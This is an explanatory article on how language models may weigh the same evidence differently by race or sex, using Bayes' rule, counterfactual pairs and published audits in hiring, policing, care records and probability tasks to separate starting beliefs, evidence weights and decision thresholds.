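# Unequal weighting of the same evidence by demographic group in language model reasoning

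## What it means to weigh the same evidence differently

A language model is a computer program trained on a large body of writing to continue text, and it answers a question by producing a likely continuation. Companies and researchers now give such models facts about people and ask for a judgment, such as whether an applicant suits a job or whether a visitor looks suspicious. One possible fault in these judgments is unequal weighting of evidence, where the model treats a fact as decisive for a person from one demographic group (a race, a sex, an age band) but gives the same fact less weight, or ignores it, for a person from another.

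Suppose a prompt describes two men at the door of a house, one carrying a package and the other wearing a hoodie. It states that one is a courier and the other a thief, and asks a model which is which. In the original version, the man with the package is white and the man in the hoodie is Black. The model answers that the man in the hoodie is the thief, on the grounds that couriers carry packages and a hood hides the face. A second version swaps the racial labels and changes nothing else. Now the model answers that the man with the package is the thief, since he may have just taken it from the doorstep, and doesn't mention the hoodie.

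Either answer would seem acceptable on its own. Couriers carry packages, and so do people who steal them. A hood can hide a face, but many people, including couriers, wear one in cold weather. Someone who saw only one answer might find it hasty but would have little reason to call it unfair, because it draws a plausible inference from a fact in the scene and never mentions race. The problem appears when the two answers are compared. A reader who went by the clues alone, whatever rule they used, would have picked the man in the hoodie both times or the man with the package both times. The model instead picked the Black man both times, citing whichever clue he had.

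(The verdicts by themselves don't quite prove that the weights changed. A model that started out suspicious enough of one group could weigh both clues identically in both scenes and still accuse the same man twice. What points to the weights is the package, which counts towards innocence in one answer and towards guilt in the other.)

The doorstep setting is fairly realistic. Amazon describes a Ring doorbell feature that works out who is at the door from what visitors wear, hold or do. As an example of what Google's cameras can now report, *Gemini for Home* describes a postal driver placing a package on the porch and walking away.

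People also use or test models on judgments of this kind in hiring, credit, policing and medicine. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash score freelancers against project descriptions, and chose that model partly because the marketplace they studied already used it. In credit, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a search for influences on loan approvals that models fail to mention, which found a gender bias in all five runs on one model. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, showed three models 928 doorbell videos and asked whether someone should call the police. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) audits how models assess patients' pain. In all of these settings the model has many facts and no fixed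 rule for how much each should count, so it could weigh them differently for different groups.

### Pairs, cues and traces

Detecting unequal weighting requires two inputs that are identical except for the person's group. Researchers call these a counterfactual pair, and the pair is a flip if the model gives the two inputs different verdicts. The two porch scenes are a flip because the model judges the man with the package to be a courier in one and a thief in the other.

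It takes care to build pairs of descriptions that differ only in demographic group. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) drew up to 5,000 records from each of three data sets, on income, reoffending and credit default, and used a fixed template to turn each record into a short description. They then changed only the sex or race field and ran the template again. The two descriptions matched byte for byte, except for the adjective naming the group and any pronouns that had to agree with it. Any difference in the model's response therefore can't come from a change in wording elsewhere in the description.

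A demographic cue is the word, name or image feature that tells the model a person's group. In the porch example it is a plain label, but cues can be less direct. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to models with four kinds of cue. For a question about unexplained weight loss, the cue might be a stored note that the user's name is Tyrone, a stored note that the user is a Black male, a rewording in African American Vernacular English, or an earlier conversation about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power. When the kind of cue was the same, the shifts in the models' responses for Black and white users correlated at about 0.98. For the same group under different kinds of cue, the correlation was about 0.66. How the prompt signalled a group mattered more than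 which group it signalled, so a finding based on names may not apply to dialect.

Whether the cue states the group or only implies it can matter too. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) compares stated group labels with indirect cues, which are characteristics from which a model has to infer the group. When the question left the answer open, as the porch question does, all eight open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) showed more bias under indirect cues than under stated labels. The closed commercial models showed almost no bias under indirect cues when the context settled the answer.

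The last concept is the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer. Many current models produce one by default, sometimes pages long. In the porch case, the trace would contain the remarks about hoods and doorsteps. A trace is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer, but it is not guaranteed to do so. For example, a trace could discuss the package at length even if the package had no effect on the answer.

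### The definition and its two forms

Fix a claim about a person (that he is a thief), a clue (that he carries a package) and everything else in the input. Get the model's score for the claim with the clue present and again with the clue removed. The score might be a rating that the model writes down, or the probability it gives to "yes" as its next word. The difference between the two scores is the clue's weight. Then change the demographic cue and repeat:

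weight for group A = score(A, with clue) − score(A, without clue)

weight for group B = score(B, with clue) − score(B, without clue)

The model weighs the clue unequally if these two weights differ by more than chance would produce. They may differ in size or, as with the package, in sign.

The definition takes four inputs, but a counterfactual pair supplies only two. A flip between the pair's answers therefore shows that the group made a difference, but not whether the model gave a clue a different weight or made different assumptions before considering it.

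Hoffmann and colleagues looked for unequal weight in this strict sense by asking whether their model applied different evaluation rules to different groups. It did, but the differences were small. For example, a lack of experience counted less against men with Arabic-sounding names than against men with European ones, while a weak reputation on the platform counted more against them.

This fault can affect what a model writes as well as how far its score moves. In this form, called selective mention, the model mentions a clue for one group and omits it for the other, although both inputs contain it. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested this by having models summarise the care records of 617 older people in London, along with a copy of each record with the gender swapped. Where a summary by Google's Gemma listed a man's delirium, chest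 infection and Covid-19, the summary for the otherwise identical woman referred only to "subsequent health complications". Rickman checked whether the models had invented the extra illnesses and found only 18 invented medical terms in about 1.6 million opportunities across all the models, so the difference came mostly from omitting the women's conditions. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between the sexes on the same records. Both models date from 2024, so the results are limited evidence about current ones, but the contrast shows that the fault is not inevitable in language models.

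Unequal weight and selective mention can occur separately, because a model can mention a clue that didn't affect its verdict or omit one that did. Selective mention can occur even when the verdict is the same for both groups. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, imagines a model rejecting two equally qualified applicants. It tells one which experience was lacking and that a new application would be welcome, but gives the other a single curt sentence. The example is good, but Veldanda's measurements of such gaps are weaker than they look. They record the size of the difference within each pair and ignore its direction, so even random variation in wording adds to the measured disparity.

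Jain and colleagues use a related but broader term, norm inconsistency, for models that apply different norms in similar situations. It also covers a model that answers that no crime is happening in a video but still recommends calling the police, regardless of who is on the screen. They also found that GPT-4 referred to delivery workers more often when the video came from a mostly white neighbourhood, which resembles the porch example. But these were real videos, not counterfactual pairs, so the videos from those neighbourhoods may have shown more couriers.

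### What it is easy to confuse it with

If a model wrote that Black men are more likely to be thieves, that one answer would be enough to show that it had stated a stereotype. Developers have worked to stop their models from writing such things, but this doesn't necessarily change how the models weigh evidence. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of a model that rejects the question "Are men better at leadership?" and cautions against gender bias, while bias still affects its decisions. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings that many models designed to be explicitly unbiased still show biased associations on tasks modelled on psychology experiments. Searching a model's answers for offensive sentences is therefore a poor test for unequal weighting, and it would find nothing in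 either porch answer.

A lower average score for a group is a different fault from unequal weighting. Suppose a model takes half a point off every woman's application and otherwise treats all applications alike. Women's average score is lower, but every clue has the same weight for them as for men. Weights can also differ when average scores barely do. In the hiring experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, the weights differed between the groups, even though a female or Arabic-sounding name moved the average score by 0.002 points or less on a ten-point scale, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

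Averages can hide flips as well. When Pan and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-32B to predict reoffending, 344 pairs flipped only once the model reasoned before answering. In 170 of them it predicted that the white version of the defendant alone would reoffend, and in 174 the non-white version alone. The two directions all but cancel. (Whether one should call this prejudice is another matter. An even split fits a model that is touchy about a single word at least as well as it fits one that is harder on a group. *Belief-Sim* (2026), a study of simulated susceptibility to misinformation, carries the same warning: flips do not always mean stereotyping, and a low flip rate does not guarantee fairness.)

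Answers can also differ by chance, because a language model usually draws each next word at random from among the likely ones. *Instability Floors* (2026) ran 16 invented patient cases through a clinical model ten times each, with nothing changed, and compared the runs in pairs. The model's action differed in 8.7% of the comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for decisions to escalate to intensive care and 17.9% for caution about controlled substances. An auditor who had swapped the patients' race between runs would have seen the action change at about these rates even if race had no effect.

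Small models can be even less consistent. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) asked one which parents were attentive, and it named the low-income parents in one run and the affluent parents in two others, although only the random shuffling of the test had changed. Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect, changing between 38% and 73% of answers on the noisiest models. This is one reason the porch scenes should keep the package and the hoodie in the same order when the labels are swapped.

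Comparing the flip rate, which is how often the answer changes when the group does, with how often repeated runs of an unchanged input disagree is necessary but insensitive. As *Instability Floors* points out, a real effect of the group adds only its square to the flip rate. Say a model calls the man with the package a thief in 50% of runs when he is white and in 60% when he is Black. Two runs of an unchanged scene disagree about 49% of the time, averaged over the two versions, while one run of each version disagrees 50% of the time. The gap of ten percentage points has raised the flip rate by only one. A better test tracks the direction of the difference by running both scenes many times and counting how often the model accuses the Black man and how often it accuses the white man.

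## Starting belief, weight and threshold

Many runs of the porch scenes could show that the model accuses the Black man more often without showing why. The model may have assigned a higher probability to his guilt before considering the package, given the package less weight in his case, or required more certainty before clearing him. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives, distinguishes these explanations.

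### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.5 is the same as odds of 1, a probability of 0.8 is odds of 4, and a probability of 0.1 is odds of 1/9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The old odds express the starting belief. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the clue is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, the claim might be that the man at the door is the courier, and the clue that he is carrying a package. If 80% of couriers who come to a door carry a package and 20% of thieves do, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the odds that he is the courier were 1, seeing the package raises them to 4, which is a probability of 0.80.

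A likelihood ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Swapping the racial labels in the porch scene changed whether the model's explanations used the package as evidence for the claim or against it.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log(likelihood ratio)

The last term is the clue's weight. In natural logarithms, a ratio of 4 has a weight of 1.39, a ratio of 1 has a weight of 0 and a ratio of 1/4 has a weight of −1.39. This matches the earlier definition of weight (the score with the clue minus the score without it) if the score is in log-odds. A ratio of 4 raises the probability for one man from 0.50 to 0.80, for another from 0.10 to 0.31 and for a third from 0.90 to 0.97. An auditor who subtracted the raw probabilities would get three different weights, 0.30,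 0.21 and 0.07, even though the clue's ratio was 4 each time.

### Three versions of the courier case

In each version below, the model calls a man the courier if the probability reaches its threshold, and otherwise treats him as the thief. Each cell lists the white man's figure first and the Black man's second.

| What differs | Starting belief | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the package | Threshold | Called the courier? |
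|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.50 / 0.10 | 4 / 4 | 0.80 / 0.31 | 0.75 / 0.75 | yes / no |
| Weight | 0.50 / 0.50 | 4 / 1 | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.75 | yes / no |
| Threshold | 0.50 / 0.50 | 4 / 4 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.90 | yes / no |

With unequal starting beliefs, the model gives the white man an even chance of being the courier before it considers the package, and gives the Black man one chance in ten. The package multiplies both men's odds by 4. The white man's odds rise from 1 to 4, which is above the threshold, while the Black man's rise from 1/9 to 4/9, which is below it. The model gives both packages the same weight, 1.39, though someone who saw only the two verdicts might say that it had ignored the Black man's package.

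With unequal weighting in the strict sense, both men start at a probability of 0.50, but when the man is Black, the model treats thieves as just as likely as couriers to carry a package. Seeing the package therefore leaves his probability at 0.50.

With unequal thresholds, the model reaches the same confidence about both men but requires 0.80 to clear the white man and 0.90 to clear the Black man.

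### Telling them apart

The verdicts are the same in all three versions, so it takes further questions to separate them. The auditor needs each man's probability of being the courier with and without the package. If the answers without it differ, the starting beliefs differ. If adding it moves the two men's log-odds by different amounts, the weights differ. If the two men finish on the same probability and still get different verdicts, the thresholds differ. (Nothing stops a model from having two or three of these faults at once, which is a good reason to ask all the questions.)

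Another, more direct way to measure the weight is to ask the model how often couriers carry packages and how often thieves do. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for checking whether models revise their probabilities rationally, lists both likelihoods among the things to ask for, along with the starting and final beliefs. The likelihoods provide a check, because the weight they imply should match how far the model's answer moved.

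If the model gives only a yes or a no, a starting belief and a threshold become hard to tell apart. The model clears a man when his starting odds times the ratio reach the threshold odds, so the clue must have a ratio of at least

threshold odds ÷ starting odds

A threshold of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. If the starting belief about a man is 0.50, reaching that threshold takes a clue with a likelihood ratio of 3, and if it is 0.10, the ratio must be 27. A starting belief of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.90 requires a ratio of 9, and so does a starting belief of 0.25 with a threshold of 0.75, so no set of yes-or-no verdicts could distinguish these two cases.

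An experiment with no people in it shows the same overlap. *Represented but misread* (2026) had models judge whether texts were AI-written, and changed only the share of AI texts stated in the prompt, from 20% to 80%. This changed the starting belief, but it appeared in the results as a change of threshold in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share.

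Even with only a model's verdicts, an auditor can more easily separate weight from starting belief and threshold by varying the strength of the evidence. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) borrows this method from signal detection theory, which models an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. The paper plots how often a model answers yes against the amount of evidence for yes. The slope of the curve measures the model's sensitivity to the evidence, and the point where the answers change from mostly no to mostly yes measures the cut-off. In the porch example, the evidence might range from a package alone to a package, a uniform and a van in the street. If the Black man's curve had the same slope as the white man's but lay further to the right, the likely cause would be a lower starting belief or a higher threshold. A flatter curve would suggest that the evidence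 counted for less in his case.

### Why each can still be a fault

Following Bayes' rule perfectly doesn't justify a model's unequal starting beliefs, because the rule doesn't supply them. Nothing on the porch supports a figure of 0.1, so it would have to come from whatever the model absorbed about Black men in training, and it may be false. Even an accurate group statistic disadvantages individuals who did nothing to deserve it. The honest Black courier needs evidence nine times as strong as the white courier does. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) point out in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others* that the law forbids using group membership to assess guilt in criminal trials, whatever the statistics.

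An unequal starting belief can also go uncorrected because the evaluator gathers less evidence. *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025) reports that human evaluators who were more biased at the start were less likely to acquire information that might have changed their minds. The result is about people, but an AI agent that can decide whether to look at another camera or open another file could also stop early.

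Starting beliefs matter most when there is little other evidence. If a clue had a ratio of 1,000, the men who started at 0.50 and 0.10 would both finish above 0.99. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) found a pattern like this in eleven models that classified emergency calls. Adding one demographic detail to a transcript shifted the classification by 0.015 on average when the call contained signs of a threat, and by 0.207 when it didn't. Unequal starting beliefs would produce that result, but so would unequal weights on the weaker clues that remained, and the averages aren't enough to tell which was the cause.

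Weighting the same evidence differently for two groups is a factual mistake unless the evidence is less reliable for one of them.

A threshold, by contrast, reflects how bad each kind of error is. Clearing a man only at odds of 3 makes sense if trusting a thief is three times as bad as turning away a courier, and waiting for odds of 9 makes sense if it is nine times as bad. A model that applies the higher threshold to the Black man acts as if wrongly turning him away mattered only a third as much, or as if a Black thief did three times the damage. It is hard to see what could justify that. People also apply unequal thresholds, and Cao and colleagues cite 1997 research by Biernat and Kobrynowicz, which found that women had to meet a higher threshold than men to demonstrate competence.

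In deployed systems the threshold often sits outside the model, in the software that acts on its answer. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, tested six "decision models", which return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers so that software can act on the top one. The maker of one of them suggests acting only above a certain confidence, and its example setting is equivalent to a probability of 0.75 for a yes-or-no question. Applying the same threshold to everyone rules out unequal thresholds but doesn't make the verdicts equal. Five of the six models gave women a slightly higher probability of a favourable answer than otherwise identical men, by at most 1.5 percentage points on average. Swapping the gender changed between 34 and 110 of 3,150 top answers, because a small shift changes the answer only for people whose probability was already near the cutoff.

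When many cases lie near the threshold, the effect can be much larger. Havinga also gave the models children's phrases with no hint of gender and asked who had written them. One model gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59, but "girl" made up 89% of its top answers that named a boy or a girl. A gap in verdicts is therefore a poor measure of the underlying gap in belief.

### A man or a woman who "performed surgery"

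Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for every quantity in Bayes' rule separately, using a task from a study of people by Cao and colleagues. The model reads about two hospital colleagues, a man and a woman. One is a doctor and the other is a nurse, but the model isn't told which. It first estimates the chance that each of them is the doctor. It is then told that the man (or, in other sessions, the woman) recently "performed surgery on a patient", and estimates the chances again. It also estimates what percentage of doctors and of nurses of that person's gender perform surgery.

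Each model produced 420 responses, half about the man and half about the woman. In half of the sessions the question about percentages came first, and in the other half it came last. For comparison, Vitali and Banaji reanalysed the answers of 294 people from the original study. These are the average chances that each person is the doctor, before and after the news about the surgery:

| | Man, before → after | Woman, before → after | Answers putting nurses who operate at 0% |
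|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69% → 86% | 30% → 78% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 73% → 96% | 28% → 95% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65% → 98% | 36% → 99% | 100% |

The people's results are close to the first version of the courier case. They started with a strong expectation that the man was the doctor. Among those who allowed that some nurses operate, the median likelihood ratio was 3.3 for both genders, so they weighted the clue roughly equally for men and women. The eight-point gap they finished with came from their starting expectation.

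The models started with a similar expectation and finished with almost no gap. The reason is in the last column. If no nurse ever performs surgery, the likelihood ratio has a denominator of zero and is infinite. Any starting belief above zero then becomes certainty, and comparing the two weights is meaningless because both are infinite. The estimate is also wrong. As Cao and colleagues note, surgery includes procedures such as cutting out skin cancers, which nurses can and do perform. So although the experiment elicited the right quantities, it can't show whether these models weigh the same act differently for men and women.

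The models' final answers didn't follow from their own numbers either. An infinite ratio requires a final answer of 100%, but GPT-4o gave 100% in only 6% of its responses and Claude in 63%. GPT-4o's average answers, taken without the stated percentages, imply that the surgery multiplied the man's odds by about 9 and the woman's by about 49. These figures are rough, because averages of probabilities don't convert cleanly into odds and a single percentage point changes the odds a great deal near 100%. GPT-4o gave the man and the woman different starting probabilities but almost identical final ones, so the surgery must have counted for more in one case than in the other, unless it was conclusive.

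The order of the questions made a large difference. When Claude estimated the percentages first, all 210 of its final answers were 100%. When it estimated them last, its median final answer was 95%. Even its starting belief, which should be the most stable quantity, changed with the order. Its median estimate of the chance that the man was the doctor was 71% in one order and 50% in the other. GPT-4o's final answers averaged 95% for the man and 93% for the woman with the percentages first, but 96% and 98% with the percentages last. An auditor who used only one order could therefore have reported a small bias in either direction. The people's answers also changed with the order, but they were higher for the man in both.

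### Judging someone else for the same answer

Cao and colleagues designed their study around a conflict between statistics and fairness. Suppose a man and a woman each performed surgery. If most doctors are men and some nurses operate, the man is somewhat more likely to be a doctor. But of 199 people who considered this case, 93% said the two were equally likely to be doctors. They then read about someone who had said the man was more likely, and rated that statement for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. The average rating was 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

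In another of their studies, people could share up to 30 cents with person X. They gave 4 cents on average if X had favoured the man and 10 cents if X had said the two were equal. Disapproval depended on the profession, and the average ratings were only slightly below neutral for butchers, firefighters and construction workers.

In the sharpest test, the same 348 people did both tasks. They first estimated the chance that someone who had talked to air traffic control during a flight was the pilot rather than the flight attendant. Their final answers averaged 90% for a man and 68% for a woman. After some trivia questions, they did the task about person X and the surgeons, and again rated the statement below the midpoint, at 3.3. Even those who gave X the lowest possible rating on every item had thought a man more likely than a woman to be the pilot, by an estimated 92% to 81%.

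Cao and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two responses. Both a sexist and a statistician might say what X said. If people believe that sexists are more common than statisticians, they can also use Bayes' rule to condemn X. They would then have reasoned consistently, applying one statistic to the pilots and another to X. This explains why they disliked X, but they were still criticising a conclusion they had reached themselves.

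Vitali and Banaji ran the same sequence 840 times with each model. On average, GPT-4o rated person X at 2.2 and Claude rated X at 1.0, the bottom of the scale. In a separate experiment with money to share, Claude gave X nothing when X favoured the man and 15 cents when X called the two equal, while GPT-4o gave about 15 cents in both cases.

The charge of hypocrisy fits the models slightly less well than the people. If a model's answer is that no nurse ever operates, there are good grounds for it to rate X as inaccurate, because anyone who has performed surgery must then be the doctor, whether a man or a woman. The models' answers about pilots are harder to defend. In over 90% of sessions, they answered that no flight attendant ever talks to air traffic control, which should have made the probability of being the pilot 100% for both the man and the woman. Instead, Claude averaged 99% for the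 man and 95% for the woman, and GPT-4o averaged 98% and 92%, so the expectation that pilots are men still affected their estimates.

Auditors should avoid asking models about fairness in the abstract. When Vitali and Banaji presented both surgeons together, each model rated the two equally likely to be doctors in all 210 of its responses. The gap between the pilots appeared only when the models evaluated one person at a time.

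### Whether newer models do better

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet belong to an earlier generation, and models have since become much better at this kind of arithmetic. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models revise their probabilities more consistently. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally break Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact result in the simpler version of an invented protein-classification task, and came close in a harder version when they could run code.

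In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether the probabilities that seven recent models give in separate conversations are consistent with one another. For example, the probability a model gives that a claim is true should match the one calculated from its answers to three other questions: how likely the source is to be careful, how likely the claim is to be true if the source is careful, and how likely it is to be true if the source isn't. The average error in log-odds was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.37 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. These errors are small compared with a package weight of 1.39, but they would matter to an auditor looking for a difference of a few tenths between groups, especially as rewording a question moved some models' results by half a unit or more.

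None of these tests involved demographic groups. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test that does, in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*. They told models from OpenAI and Anthropic about two urns, one with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue, and gave the probability that the red urn had been chosen. The models saw one chip from the chosen urn. Another participant then drew a chip and announced its colour. These reports were true 80% of the time, but the models were not told this. They had to estimate how reliable the participant was, and then how probable the red urn was.

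The participant's reliability fixes the likelihood ratio of the report. If *p* is the share of red chips in the red urn (and of blue chips in the blue one) and *q* is the reliability, a report of "red" has the ratio

((1 − p) + q(2p − 1)) ÷ (p − q(2p − 1))

With 70% red chips and a reliability of 0.8, this ratio is 0.62/0.38, or about 1.6. It rises to 4 as the urns become perfectly distinct. At a reliability of 0.5, it is 1 for any urn, so the report has no weight. The urns, chips, starting probability and reports were the same for every participant. Only the description changed, for example from "a white male professor" to "a Black male professor". Any difference in how much the report changed the model's estimate is therefore a difference in weight, as in the second version of the courier case.

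The smaller of the two GPT-5.6 models, set to high reasoning effort, put the reliability at exactly 0.5 for 46% of participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white. When it gave any other figure, the average was slightly higher for Black participants, at 0.85 against 0.81. These two differences partly cancel in an overall average. For the two male professors, the model dismissed the Black professor's report in 27% of sessions and the white professor's in 10%, but the average reliability was 0.77 for both, so an audit of average trust would have missed the difference.

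Part of this might have come from the prompt, which described 0.5 as "no information". When Arnold and colleagues removed that phrase, the model dismissed fewer reports, but the difference remained, with 27% dismissed for Black participants and 3% for white participants.

The unequal weighting is strong in one current model, but it can't be assumed in others. Claude Opus 5 never dismissed a report, and rated Black participants slightly more reliable than white ones (0.91 against 0.86 at high effort). Claude Sonnet 5 showed no significant racial difference in dismissals. The larger GPT-5.6 model, at low effort, dismissed white participants more often than Black ones. With Claude Fable 5.1, a safety filter blocked over half the sessions before the model could answer, including 66% of those with a Black participant and 41% of those with a white one.

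In nine of the ten configurations, including the one with the largest gap, the models combined the evidence almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires, so better arithmetic wouldn't have helped. The inequality came from the reliability, which the model has to supply before it can apply the rule. The experiment also shows that a starting belief about one thing can become a weight on another, because what the model assumes about the participant before any report arrives determines how much the report counts.

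Instructions made matters worse. A warning that the reports "are not always accurate" led the smaller GPT-5.6 model to dismiss far more of them and widened the racial gap from 21 to 35 points. When Arnold and colleagues told it to treat the description as irrelevant, it dismissed most reports from every group. They got better results with feedback, having models play twelve rounds with the same participant, scoring each stated reliability and revealing after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the gap between Black and white participants with identical records was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations they tried. This kind of feedback isn't available to a model that judges a stranger from one doorbell clip.

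## Whether a group difference in weight can be justified

The best defence of a model that weighs the same evidence differently for two groups is that evidence can be less reliable for one group than for another, and a good reasoner gives less weight to less reliable evidence. If both claims are true, unequal weighting is sometimes correct.

The argument is valid, and cases that fit it are easy to find. Suppose an employer compares school grades from two countries. Schools in country A all mark to a national standard, while each school in country B sets its own. The employer should be less impressed by a top grade from country B than by one from country A, and also less worried by a poor one. Most of what follows depends on the second point.

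### The reliability model

Economists use the term statistical discrimination for treating people differently because their group seems to carry information about them. They contrast it with taste-based discrimination, which comes from dislike. Edmund Phelps gave the idea a mathematical form in a 1972 paper, "The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism", and Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, reworked it. In their version an employer wants to know a worker's true skill but sees only a signal, such as a test score, which equals the skill plus a random error. The employer's best estimate is

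estimate = (1 − γ) × group mean + γ × signal

where γ (gamma) is the reliability of the signal:

γ = variance of true skill ÷ (variance of true skill + variance of the error)

γ is 1 for a test with no error, so the employer can go by the score alone, and 0 for a test that is pure noise, so the employer should ignore the score and guess the group mean for everyone. This is Bayes' rule for a continuous quantity, with the group mean as the starting belief and γ as the weight on the score.

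Suppose two groups have the same mean skill, 50, and the same standard deviation, 20. The test's error has a standard deviation of 10 in group A and about 24.5 in group B, which makes γ 0.8 in group A and 0.4 in group B. A score of 80 then gives an estimate of 74 in group A and 62 in group B. A score of 20 gives an estimate of 26 in group A and 38 in group B.

Aigner and Cain don't count this as discrimination between the groups. If employers pay people according to these estimates, both groups earn the same on average, as they should, because the low scorers in group B gain what the high scorers lose. But a skilled worker in group B still earns less, on average, than an equally skilled worker in group A. Among people whose true skill is 80, the average estimate is 74 in group A and 62 in group B.

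### A test for the defence

Low reliability moves both high and low estimates towards the group mean. If favourable evidence about a group's members gets less weight because the measure is unreliable for that group, unfavourable evidence from the same measure must get less weight too.

The same holds for clues that are either present or absent. In the earlier example, 80% of couriers and 20% of thieves carried a package, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4 for a package and 0.25 for empty hands. If the figures in another group are 60% and 40%, the ratio for a package falls to 1.5, but the ratio for empty hands rises to 0.67. A model that gives less weight to a Black man's package on these grounds should also give less weight to his empty hands as evidence that he is a thief.

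Unreliability also can't reverse which hypothesis a piece of evidence supports, because it can move a likelihood ratio towards 1 but not past it. Black thieves would have to carry packages to doors more often than Black couriers do for both of the porch model's readings of the package to be sound.

So if a group's incriminating clues count for more while its exonerating clues count for less, the explanation must lie elsewhere. Some candidates are easy to compare in numbers. Each row below changes what an evaluator believes about group B:

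| Belief about group B | Estimate with no score | With a score of 80 | With a score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as group A | 50 | 74 | 26 |
| Scores are less reliable (γ = 0.4) | 50 | 62 | 38 |
| Scores are less reliable and the mean is 30 | 30 | 50 | 26 |
| Scores are 15 points too high (γ = 0.8) | 50 | 62 | 14 |

When the evaluator combines low reliability with a lower mean for group B, the low scorer in group B gets the same 26 as the low scorer in group A, but the high scorer gets 50 instead of 74. The evaluator started group B at 30, so the good score raised the estimate by 20 and the bad score lowered it by only 4. Most of the gap comes from the starting belief, so anyone defending the gap has to defend that belief.

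The last row has the lopsided pattern. A note in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) mentions this case, in which an evaluator believes that one group's signals are inflated by a constant amount and subtracts it. The good score then raises the estimate by 12 instead of 24, and the bad score lowers it by 36 instead of 24. An auditor who tried only the good score would get 62 and couldn't tell whether the evaluator was correcting for inflation or treating the score as less reliable. In the porch case, the equivalent would be a suspicion that Black men's packages are props. That could be true of the thieves in some neighbourhood, but it would need evidence about Black visitors in particular.

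It is also mathematically possible that reliability differs from clue to clue, so that in one group a package is weak evidence and a hoodie is strong evidence. The hiring model that Hoffmann and colleagues studied had a mixed pattern of this sort for men with Arabic-sounding names. But each clue then needs its own justification. If every exonerating clue were unreliable in the same group and every incriminating clue were reliable, it would be hard to believe that this was a coincidence.

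A difference in weight that favors neither group on average can still lead to verdicts that favor one. Suppose an employer hires everyone with an estimate of at least 65. If both groups have a mean of 50, a worker in group A needs a score of 68.75 and a worker in group B needs 87.5. Low scorers in group B get higher estimates than group A workers with the same scores, but this doesn't help them because their estimates are still below 65. Aigner and Cain describe an extreme case in which the test is perfect for white workers and worthless for Black workers, and employers hire only people whose estimates are above the average. These employers hire half of the white workers and none of the Black workers, although the two groups are equally skilled.

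A lenient cut-off reverses the advantage. If the employer turns away only people with estimates below 35, a worker in group A needs a score of 31.25 and a worker in group B needs 12.5. A model that presumes visitors innocent should therefore clear more people from a group whose clues it considers unreliable. If it clears fewer of them under both a strict and a lenient cut-off, low reliability alone can't explain the difference.

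Aigner and Cain also consider employers who dislike uncertainty and subtract something from the estimate when the signal is poor. In the example above, group B's discount would have to exceed group A's by more than 12 points before its low scorers fell behind. Aigner and Cain doubted that real discounts were large enough to explain the pay gaps they had in mind, partly because large firms can absorb a few bad hires. (In any case, such a discount expresses how much the employer minds a mistake. It doesn't change what the score shows.)

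Finally, an evaluator might settle on the verdict first and then weigh the clues to fit it, which no fact about reliability could excuse.

### Do the premises hold?

Phelps and his successors disagreed about which group had the less reliable signals. For most of his paper, Phelps assumed that the test's error was the same for both races and that skill varied more among Black workers, which makes the test more reliable for them. Aigner and Cain found this "unappealing". They cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less well for Black students than for white ones, and assumed instead that the test was less reliable for Black workers. Their version predicts that low-scoring Black workers will earn more than white workers with the same scores, unless something else outweighs the effect. They knew of no data that showed this, and concluded that models of this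 kind probably don't explain most discrimination in the labour market.

That history is a reason to be wary of the defence when someone offers it after the fact. A test can be more reliable for either group, depending on how much the people in each group vary and how noisy the test is, so without measurements someone can choose whichever assumption fits the gap.

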